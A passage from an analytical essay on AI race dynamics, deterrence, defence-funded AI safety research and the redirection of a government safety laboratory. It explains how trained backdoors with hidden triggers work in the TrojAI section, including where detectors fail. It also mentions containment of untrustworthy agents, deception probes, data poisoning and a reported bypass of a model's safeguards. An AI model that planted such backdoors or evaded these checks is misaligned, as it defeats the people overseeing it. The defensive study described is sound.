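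Katzke and Futerman think the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Many people instead compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative numbers, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Restraint is better whenever p is more than one in nine, so an agreement could work even if inspectors were far from perfect.

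The conclusion depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2. If it were worth 12, racing would always be the better choice and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The low value makes sense for someone who expects a lone winner to face war, loss of control or a coup, but an official who thinks those dangers are manageable will set it much higher.

Katzke and Futerman also admit that a rational government can decide to race. In their example, American officials see a 10% chance that their own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If they fear Chinese dominance as much as loss of control, they will race. An agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10% to change their minds.

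The trap applies to Aschenbrenner's project and probably to the programme that the U.S.-China Commission proposed in 2024. It applies less to ordinary competition, because a government that wants AI for its factories or for somewhat better drones isn't relying on a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that America could seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

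### When disaster is worse than defeat

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2013 model by allowing a disaster to be worse than a defeat. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A pausing state takes every precaution. A racing state gets a head start, but if it wins there is a 15% risk of disaster, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. C is the harm from a disaster divided by the benefit of a safe victory, so C = 2 means the harm would be twice the benefit. The more capable state doesn't always win, because nobody knows how hard superintelligence is to build.

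For two equally capable states, their equations give the following thresholds.

| Situation | A joint pause can last if C is above | A state pauses even if its rival races if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If C is below the first threshold, both states race. If C is between the first and second thresholds, they face Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. If C is above the second, each state pauses whatever the other does. More uncertainty about the technology makes a pause easier, because neither state can be confident that racing would win.

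The equations give Aschenbrenner some support when one state is ahead. If its lead is twice the head start gained by racing, uncertainty is low and the winner takes everything, the leader does best by pausing even while the follower races. The follower then has about an 18% chance of winning, and the overall risk of disaster is under 3%. If the leader raced as well, the follower's chance would drop to about 5%, but the risk of disaster would return to 15%. By pausing, a president would have to accept a higher chance of defeat for a lower chance of catastrophe, which would be hard to defend to voters who had heard only about the race.

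Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order and the founding of safety institutes. Some of that evidence has been out of date since Trump returned to office. The *Qiushi* essay and Burnham's call for human control are better evidence for their claim, but neither China nor Britain has offered to pause. The model also represents each country as a single decision-maker, although a president facing an election may care more about next year than about a distant disaster.

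Other models differ on how easily rivals could cooperate. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, includes the returns that countries earn on the way to AGI and their beliefs about its cost and timing. A country that profits at every stage has a reason to continue even if it doubts that anyone will win outright. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also for RAND, adds risks that build up as AI advances, such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

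### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Countries might also restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. China would have two reasons to stop an American superintelligence project. If the project succeeded, China would be at America's mercy, and if it failed, an uncontrolled AI could threaten everyone.

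The sabotage could begin with spying and secret tampering, for example by an insider who corrupts the training data. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply might follow, and missiles would be a later resort. Burying the data centre would not help much, because the project would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. It would also make construction take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

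Hendrycks and colleagues therefore oppose a state project to build superintelligence. They describe the Commission's proposal as a desert compound full of chips and top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals, and say satellites could easily find it. The Commission proposed no such compound, but the objection doesn't depend on one, because satellites can also see a company's data centres.

They don't expect the stand-off to last on its own. Each side would need to know how the other would respond to its actions. Governments should put large data centres far from cities. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots. States could also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable.

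Critics doubt that the threat would be reliable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that such a system is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has the means to disrupt it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), prefer deterrence to a race because it slows both countries down. But they warn that better defences against hacking and secret sabotage could leave missiles as the only threat, which would be dangerously unstable.

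Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or America going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction won't risk a war to prevent it. A government might take that risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, but by then it would have little time to act.

Security scholars disagree about how destabilising a race would be. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress towards AGI could make relations between great powers more stable, while Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition risks disaster. James Fearon, another contributor, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligent attacker. If he is right, no state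 can win decisively, and governments have less reason to race or to sabotage a rival.

Deterrence would put a public safety laboratory with its own frontier-scale computers at risk of attack, because a rival, like Gan's inspectors, might be unable to tell the laboratory's safety research from capability research. The laboratory might need to publish its work or admit foreign inspectors to protect itself. A grant programme would not have this problem, because it has no large data centre to attack.

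### Would one merged Western project race less?

Armstrong and colleagues found that fewer teams usually means less danger. In their model, if capabilities range from 0 to 1, enmity is 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 80% with five teams and 50% with two. This seems to favour merging OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the rest into one project, although the Chinese competitors would still be in the race and, in the model, all teams are equally hostile to one another.

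In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect that merging Western AGI projects into one would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain the companies if they stayed separate. Competition also has some safety benefits, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

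They could not tell whether a merged project would race less against China. Pooling the companies' chips might increase America's lead and allow it to slow down later. But bureaucracy could waste that advantage, and China might merge its own companies or blockade Taiwan, where many advanced chips are made. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead. This last objection is the most relevant to a publicly funded safety project, because a government that wins support for a laboratory by promising victory makes it harder for that laboratory to recommend delay.

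Security is similarly uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would also attract more determined spies.

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good. Their main reason is that a single project with no competitors and close ties to the government would concentrate power, making a coup easier and giving the rest of the world less access to advanced AI. They say they could easily be wrong, and that their view depends partly on putting the risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI below 10%. Someone who considers that risk much higher could accept their analysis and still want a merger.

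A reader replying to *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* compares each new AGI to a draw from an urn that contains some dangerous systems, so more projects mean more draws. If each project had an independent 10% chance of producing a dangerous system, five projects would have a 41% chance of producing at least one. In practice, companies use similar methods and are likely to make similar mistakes, so the difference between one project and five would be smaller. Another reader thought merging the projects would slow AI development massively. That would help safety researchers if China slowed down too, but would reduce America's lead if it didn't.

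In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought again considered a joint project, this time one involving several governments. It published most of the series as unfinished research that it did not plan to continue.

### Safety research while the race continues

Some work could reduce the danger whichever country is ahead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that America make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This is defence work, but it doesn't require the government to build the most powerful AI first.

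Safety research could also reduce how much caution slows a team down. The 2013 model leaves out such research, and full safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If a public laboratory found methods that halved this penalty for both teams, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 could reach a safety level of 0.6 without falling behind. The chance of disaster would fall from 70% to 40%, as it would if the lead had doubled. A government can share such methods with its rival and still benefit, but it would lose its lead if it shared the work that produced it.

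Rendall and colleagues make a similar case for joint research with China. They think joint research might succeed even if arms control fails, and that it would make whichever country first builds superintelligence more likely to know how to control it. But officials may refuse to share safety methods that also improve capability.

A public laboratory could make the race worse if it trained its own frontier models. In the 2013 model, when everyone's capabilities are known, the danger depends on the gap between the two leading teams. A laboratory that studied existing models or trained weaker ones would not change that gap. If it overtook the second-placed team, it would narrow the gap and increase the danger, unless the laboratory and the leader trusted each other enough not to compete.

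## Can defence and intelligence agencies advance AI safety?

Defence and intelligence agencies have their own reasons to fund safety research, because even a state that wants to win an AI race needs its systems to work. An army gains nothing from a drone that attacks the wrong target or a planning system that an enemy has secretly altered. American agencies have funded some safety research since 2020, and much of the resulting work is public. But in 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted a company for refusing to drop two restrictions on the military use of its AI, which suggests that the Pentagon's interest in safety is limited.

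### The case for a security mission

A commander may have to stake lives on an AI system's answer, whereas most customers will forgive a chatbot for an occasional mistake. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, argues in *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university researchers, that military AI must be dependable in life-or-death situations and at speeds too fast for ordinary human oversight. Companies neglect this work, as they do much other safety research, because it has no immediate commercial payoff. Commanders also want systems that follow orders, which is much of what safety researchers mean by doing what users intend.

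Security agencies have resources that universities lack, including large budgets, computers cleared for secret work and intelligence about what foreign hackers are trying. They can also get companies to take part. At a workshop in January 2026, eight frontier AI companies and AI chiefs from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies helped choose the problems in DARPA's guide.

Protecting a model from theft is itself a safety measure. A thief who copies a model gets all its abilities and can ignore the developer's rules of use and train away the safeguards. Security agencies know how spies work, and they can make good protection a condition of doing business with them. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it could support classified projects.

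Finally, officials act on security threats even when they ignore other warnings. The Trump administration had mostly left AI companies alone until Anthropic's Mythos showed how well a model could hack. Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter, told Sy and Hudgins of PBS in June 2026 that Mythos had changed the conversation and the hands-off approach was more or less gone. Years of warnings about loss of control had produced nothing like that month's executive order on testing.

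### TrojAI and the search for hidden backdoors

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, has the longest record to judge. It started its Trojans in Artificial Intelligence programme, TrojAI, in 2020. A Trojan is a backdoor that someone trains into a model and that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in its input. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An enemy who tampered with its training could make it classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian, and testers who never showed it the patch would not notice the fault.

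IARPA wanted tools that could inspect a finished model, because agencies often use models from outside suppliers and cannot see how those suppliers trained them. In 2022 it extended the programme to removing backdoors as well as finding them. Teams from universities and companies wrote detectors, and government testers ran them on models the teams had not seen.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main methods of detecting backdoors. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers set by training. It is fast but works less well on larger models. The other works backwards to reconstruct the trigger that activates the backdoor, which takes far more computing but was more successful on larger models. The teams also found that clean models pick up weaknesses by accident, for example by learning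 to associate cows with grass, and that attackers can exploit these much as they would a planted backdoor. The accidental weaknesses caused false alarms, but they also mean that a tool for detecting sabotage can find ordinary safety flaws.

The detectors were more fragile than their best scores suggest. On one test of language models, the top four detectors perfectly distinguished sabotaged models from clean ones. But when testers tried them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time, the worst of the four did little better than guessing. The programme also found no way to be certain that a backdoor had been completely removed. It tested only models with seven billion parameters or fewer, which are far smaller than frontier systems.

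A model with a backdoor behaves well in tests and badly in use, as many safety researchers fear a deceptive AI would. But TrojAI was about behaviour that an attacker had planted. Reese and colleagues leave it to future researchers to study systems that act against their operators without an attacker's involvement.

Much of the work passed into public use. IARPA links to the programme's datasets, documentation and leaderboard on its website, and NIST hosted the leaderboard. AFCEA's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'* reports that the programme's manager was describing its influence on outside science before it ended. The final report gives a more modest account, in which researchers around the world used the datasets but were less involved than the team had hoped.

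TrojAI is weaker evidence that intelligence agencies can offer researchers special access. Its teams could start work on large language models only after Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023, and a university laboratory could have started at the same time.

### What DARPA is paying for now

AI Forge is DARPA's most ambitious safety programme. The 2025 AI Action Plan called for it, and DARPA runs it with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. It covers interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack, with five research challenges in each.

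Several of these challenges could have come from a civilian safety institute. One is to build a secure container for an AI agent that may be untrustworthy because it has learned goals its operator never intended. Another is to design tests that models cannot learn to recognise, including probes for deception. The challenges on manipulated models involve keeping a system reliable after an attacker has poisoned a few of its training files, or keeping a group of agents working after an enemy has taken over one of them. The partnership may also let CAISI's staff study deception by American models, a subject their mission statement omits.

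DARPA expects projects to cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more and to last up to a year, which is short for basic research. Even the smallest budget would be well above the £200,000 limit on Britain's seed grants. Participants should share their results with one another, preferably as open source, according to EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*. A post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, welcomed the programme as a way to get alignment research into military systems (*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*).

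The programme has an agenda but no results so far. In August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes.

The agenda also has a military bias. Researchers have to find ways to contain or correct an agent without making it worse at its mission. One challenge concerns systems that keep learning while in use, which an enemy could corrupt with false data. DARPA admits that the vulnerabilities are profound but has already decided that the benefits outweigh the risks. A civilian laboratory could ask whether anyone should build such systems before researchers know how to secure them.

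CLARA, another DARPA programme, combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions by applying explicit logical rules. Engineers could then check why a system reached a decision, which is similar to the aim of Britain's Safeguarded AI. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* reports that teams developing new methods must produce open-source software. Awards are worth up to $2 million over two years, according to Granted AI's *Every DARPA AI Program You Can Apply To in 2026*. Proposals were due in April 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

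DARPA's DICE is harder to call a safety programme. Its June 2026 call for proposals, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), seeks groups of AI agents that organise themselves, follow a commander's intent, suppress misbehaviour and keep going after losing some members. DARPA will test them only in simulations. Suppressing misbehaviour is safety work, but a group that is hard for an enemy to stop may also be hard for its owner to stop.

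### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The case for a security mission depends on armed forces listening when warned that a system is not reliable enough. Anthropic gave the Pentagon that warning about its model, Claude, in the winter of 2025–26.

The Pentagon and Anthropic had worked together well until then. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the contract terms allowed uses that included analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services.

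Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but still would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained both restrictions in emails to the Pentagon's Emil Michael. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably and that a mistake could be very grave, which is an engineering judgement that any careful weapons buyer should want to hear. His objection to surveillance was a political judgement about what a democracy should permit. He argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to deal with, so a use could be lawful and still do great harm.

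The Pentagon's main argument was about who decides how the military uses AI. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called the concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank aligned with Trump, adds that forces cannot plan properly if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. The argument about who decides is serious, because voters can remove a government that misuses AI but not Anthropic's board.

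However, Anthropic had less control than the word "veto" implies. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude. The fear of a supplier switching off a weapon mid-battle is therefore less convincing, but the limits were also a fairly weak safeguard.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

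Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security only days before calling it a danger, and that officials kept negotiating with it afterwards. She also accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

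The Pentagon won the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security tasks. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* The designation was still in force in late November.

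Both sides used the unpredictability of AI as an argument. Amodei thought Claude was too unreliable to kill people without human control. At a hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that this unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the company, could justify treating Claude as a risk (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). But in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. If unpredictability were the real problem, the Pentagon would have had as much reason to worry about its other AI suppliers.

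The dispute undermines part of the reliability argument. Commanders have good reason to fund research that stops a system from making mistakes or obeying an enemy. But they also count a refusal as a fault, whereas a safety researcher might want a model to refuse some orders, including lawful ones.

### The June directive

On Friday 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned the White House that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (Brennan Center, 2026) explains that the department used its power over exports of sensitive technology. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off everyone, so it disabled both models.

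This is good evidence that officials act quickly on a security threat. A civilian regulator might have spent months on a problem that could have helped criminals attack hospitals or banks.

The decision itself is harder to defend. Ramkumar said that many cybersecurity experts who had seen the findings thought other models could do some of the same things and considered the response an overreaction. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed a letter complaining that the government had taken the best models away from defenders. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some of those defenders were in the government's security agencies. Some people suspected that the Pentagon dispute had influenced the decision, but the administration's allies denied this.

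The directive, which officials issued because of the threat of cyberattack, also came before the classified tests that Trump had ordered ten days earlier could have begun. CISA, the cyber-defence agency that was supposed to help design those tests, had lost a third of its staff under Trump. The White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million, even though its experts could tell officials when to intervene.

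By August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy (Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026)). Anthropic was shut out of the market only briefly, and by November it had a newer public model, Fable 5.2.

### Are private laboratories any freer?

A public safety laboratory should be compared with real companies under government pressure, but its critics often seem to compare it with a laboratory that answers to nobody. Anthropic, for example, is a private company with a strong public commitment to safety, and within four months the government had banned its products from federal agencies and forced it to switch off its best models.

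Anthropic still had ways to resist that a government laboratory would lack. It could refuse a contract, publish its reasons, sue two sets of officials and rely on its commercial income in the meantime. The director of a state laboratory can resign, but usually can't sue the minister or sell the laboratory's work to someone else.

Anthropic told the appeals court, though, that its resistance might cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In its request for a rehearing, it argued that the ruling exposes other American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If Hegseth was right that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, most companies may give in long before a case reaches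 court.

### What a defence agency would fund, and what it might neglect

Defence agencies can probably be trusted to fund research on reliability, because their own people can die when a weapon fails. That research includes part of the loss-of-control problem, since an AI agent that pursues its own goals is useless to a commander. Defence agencies also have a direct interest in preventing theft and misuse by enemies, as the NSA's classified hacking tests show. A public laboratory could reasonably accept defence ministry money for any of this work.

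Agencies have little reason to pay for research that might limit their own activities. DARPA's guide lists privacy among the needs of military AI, and one of its fifteen challenges is partly about keeping secret data separate. None of the challenges is about which kinds of surveillance or autonomous killing a government should give up. A researcher who wanted to show that a lawful use was too dangerous would be asking the Pentagon to fund work that supports Anthropic's position against its own.

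The June directive shows that officials will stop a private company's model if they fear that foreigners could misuse it. But they would find it much harder to delay a system that their own forces wanted, especially if a rival seemed close behind.

Defence and intelligence agencies share more of their AI safety research than one might expect. Chinese researchers can use TrojAI's public datasets as easily as American researchers can, and CLARA's open-source software should be just as available. But these programmes deal with basic methods. If a defence laboratory discovered how to make frontier AI agents dependable, sharing the discovery would also make a rival's weapons more dependable. Armstrong's race model suggests that sharing it could still make both countries safer, but people in a defence ministry would be unlikely to argue for that.

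## How could a government safety laboratory be redirected?

No government has yet built a laboratory that trains frontier AI in order to study its safety, so the best guide to how one might change is the history of older agencies. Suppose Congress creates one and gives it about $10 billion a year, close to CFG's cost estimate for a European version. The president appoints the director, and the law requires the laboratory to find out how advanced AI systems fail and how to prevent it. The laboratory has 300 researchers, its own models and some of its own chips.

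A politician could redirect this laboratory without abolishing it. Presidents, legislators, security officers and defence officials already have powers that could change its work, and many of the changes would look reasonable at the time.

### Staff who wander and politicians who change their minds

Political scientists distinguish two ways an agency can leave its original purpose. In bureaucratic drift, which Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast described in 1987, the agency's staff depart from what the legislators intended. In coalitional drift, later politicians change what the agency is meant to do. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle described this second danger in a commentary printed with *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and colleagues, 1989).

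Bureaucratic drift could start with a director who finds defence work more exciting or better funded. *The Political Economy of Law*, by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (writing as McNollgast), explains that Congress often can't correct such drift, because the director needs only one ally with the power to block a new law. Suppose the Congress that founded the laboratory wanted at most 10% of its computing to go to defence, the president would like 50%, and the director quietly moves to 50%. Congress passes a bill to restore the limit, and the president vetoes it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If that many legislators will vote only for a cut to 40%, the laboratory can keep 40%, four times the original limit.

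A director who wanted more safety research than the president did would be less secure, because the president could dismiss them.

Coalitional drift would begin with an election. A new president can replace the director, issue an executive order with new priorities, and influence senior civil servants through their bonuses and promotions. New legislators can change the laboratory's work more simply, through its yearly budget, without amending its founding law. Unlike an ordinary law, which stays in force until repealed, the budget falls to zero unless Congress renews it. Outsiders would probably notice a new director and a rewritten mission statement first, as they did when Howard Lutnick renamed the American testing institute.

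The two kinds of drift are easy to confuse. In 1979, members of Congress held angry hearings at which they accused the Federal Trade Commission of straying far beyond its mandate. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, questions whether the commission had really escaped congressional control. Weingast and a colleague later argued that the commission had been doing what an earlier group of committee members wanted, and that those members had since left. Likewise, a new committee could consider the laboratory's staff out of control even if they were still doing the work they were hired to do.

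Horn and Shepsle saw a trade-off between the two dangers. If the founders put the laboratory beyond the reach of later politicians, they also make it harder for anyone to correct a director who departs from its purpose. The founders may not get the design they want, because their opponents help write the law. Wikisum, a site that summarises academic work, quotes the political scientist Terry Moe as saying that business groups used the political compromise behind the American workplace-safety agency to burden it with "an ingeniously fragmented set of bureaucratic arrangements".

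Some redirection is also legitimate. In the Harvard Law Review, Kagan, a law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, argued that presidential control makes agencies more transparent and more responsive to the public. If voters elect a president who promised to turn the laboratory toward defence, its scientists have weak democratic grounds for refusing. But this argument holds only if voters can see what the president has done with the laboratory, and they couldn't if the new work were secret.

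### Conditions on money

Legislators can also restrict what an agency may fund without changing its purpose. The best-known example in American science is the Mansfield Amendment of November 1969, which barred the Pentagon from funding any research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Congress passed it during the Vietnam War, when many people thought the military had too much influence over universities. Senator Mike Mansfield wanted civilian agencies to pay for research that had no military use.

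The deputy defence secretary, David Packard, responded on 2 December with a directive that Physics Today reprinted in part. Managers had to explain in writing how each new project would serve the military, and end any existing project that failed this test. But nobody at the Pentagon defined the test, according to GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, an audit that Mansfield had requested from Congress's accountants.

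The Army, Navy and Air Force reviewed about 6,600 projects and disqualified 434. About half of those were using that year's money, and they accounted for $8.8 million, or 2% of the research budget. The Navy gave up a 14-year study of how to prevent tooth decay because most sailors didn't serve long enough to benefit. Its reviewers also had a category for projects whose title or stated aims broke the law but could be rewritten to comply.

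The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), now called DARPA, disqualified none of its projects. Its director told Congress that he and his deputy had already reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968 and pushed the agency toward military work. The shift therefore began under new managers, almost two years before the law. GAO doubted that all the remaining projects qualified. One was a $9.6 million effort to build computer tools for behavioural scientists.

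ARPA had been the main source of money for AI research since the early 1960s. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, reports that ARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell. But Lawrence Roberts, who took over ARPA's computing office in 1969, and his successors had to justify the spending by showing that AI would be of immediate use to the military. Researchers who had worked almost without conditions now had to supply interim reports and more tangible results.

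Other pressures had the same effect. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning survey of AI, and a panel the Pentagon set up afterwards raised some of the same questions. ARPA then moved money out of robotics and into research with a defined mission. In 1983 it announced Strategic Computing, a ten-year, $1 billion programme intended to produce a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy.

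| Federal AI research money | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $44m | $86m |
| Applied | $62m | $188m |
| Basic share | 42% | 31% |

Funding for basic research nearly doubled, while its share of the total fell by about a quarter. Many AI researchers disliked the change, but as a group they had more money for fundamental questions than before. The amendment was only one of several causes, so it is weak evidence that a single clause can turn a research field into a weapons programme.

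A similar clause in the safety laboratory's budget would probably change project descriptions before it changed the research. Researchers would add a sentence on defence and continue the same work, and outsiders would struggle to tell a real change from a change in wording. The research itself might change years later, after managers had used those sentences to decide which projects to renew.

Today's defence officials are open about what they want to buy. *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense* (Pyati) reports that in November 2025 the Pentagon named six technology areas that would "define the future of American military superiority". *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examines Pentagon calls for AI research proposals from 2007 to 2023 and describes such funding as a way of enlisting academics in warfare. A government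 laboratory's staff would have less choice than those academics, because they can't turn down the laboratory's only budget.

### Classification

Classifying the laboratory's results would make later changes to its research much harder to notice, even though the experiments themselves would stay the same. An official with classification authority could begin by classifying one alarming result, such as a method for getting a model to design a pathogen, and few people would object. The official might then classify the test that produced the result, and later the whole project.

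Legislators are unlikely to find out for themselves that a laboratory has been redirected. McNollgast distinguish "police patrol" oversight, in which members of Congress look for problems themselves, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which they wait for citizens, companies or interest groups to complain. Members mostly prefer fire alarms, which take less of their time and bring them credit for solving a problem that somebody cares about. But researchers and campaigners can't complain about work they don't know exists.

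Their model can be used to estimate how much this matters. A watchdog group complains only if it expects to gain more than the complaint will cost. Suppose a group would pay up to $100,000 to prevent each percentage point of the laboratory's computing from going to weapons, and an investigation and lawsuit cost $1 million. The director can then divert 10% before the group finds a lawsuit worthwhile. If secrecy raises the cost to $5 million, the director can divert 50%. When complaints are cheap, the group may never have to file one, because a sensible director will stay below the limit.

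The American government's new tests of frontier models give some idea of what outsiders would lose. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the criteria in Trump's June 2026 order will not go through the public comment that usually precedes federal standards. Because the tests are classified, developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold. Outsiders also relied on the testing centre's publications, which have been halted.

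The first sign that a government safety laboratory had been redirected would be a gap in its publications, or papers that give conclusions without methods. Neither would prove redirection, because a laboratory that was only protecting its defensive methods would show the same signs.

### Clearances and hiring

Once some of the work is secret, the people who do it need security clearances. In the United States only citizens can normally get one, and many leading AI researchers there are foreign. Security officers would decide who could enter which rooms, and the personnel office would start to prefer candidates who could work on any project, secret or not.

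The laboratory could replace much of its staff without dismissing anybody by requiring new researchers to be eligible for a security clearance. If 15% of its 300 researchers left and were replaced each year, about 157 of the original researchers would remain after four years, and the other 143 people would have joined under the new rule. The laboratory would draw more of its staff from defence contractors and intelligence agencies, and fewer from foreign graduates of university safety groups. Cleared researchers can care deeply about safety, and some will know more than their predecessors about how spies steal models, but they may find different problems interesting.

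Clearances also let officials remove one person, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with Oppenheimer. A scientist at the safety laboratory who lost their clearance might keep their salary but lose access to the important meetings.

An early sign of this mechanism would be job advertisements that require citizenship or a security clearance. A few of these are no cause for concern, since some staff have to guard the models. A clearer warning would be a clearance requirement for jobs in basic interpretability research, which may involve nothing secret.

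### A model built for study is also an asset

This laboratory would own its model, unlike a testing institute, which borrows models from companies. Researchers would keep a version that never refuses a request so they could find out the worst the model could do, and a military cyber unit would want that same version.

People would also learn from the tests how to make the model more dangerous. Suppose the model solves 20 of 100 hacking tasks at first. The testers suspect that a skilled attacker could do better, so they give the model extra software tools, let it keep notes and train it on its failed attempts. It then solves 50. In their report, they warn that the model is riskier than it looked, which is a useful safety finding, but they also explain in the appendix how to more than double a model's success at breaking into computers.

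The defence secretary or the head of an intelligence agency could ask the president for a copy of the model and the appendix, and the president could order the laboratory to hand them over. The laboratory would keep its own copy, and its researchers might not have to change their plans. By a strict definition, the laboratory would not have drifted, because its own work would be the same. Drift would start when it began choosing what to train next to suit the defence department or the intelligence agency, for example by improving the model's hacking ability when its safety researchers had no further use for that.

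The temptation would grow with the model's power. Forethought argues that if AI improves itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become in effect a world government. Nobody knows whether this extreme case is possible, but officials would want the model even if they believed only that it would help in a race with China. Outsiders might see an agreement between the laboratory and a defence agency, or they might see nothing, since copying a file leaves the original in place.

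### Borrowed computers and data

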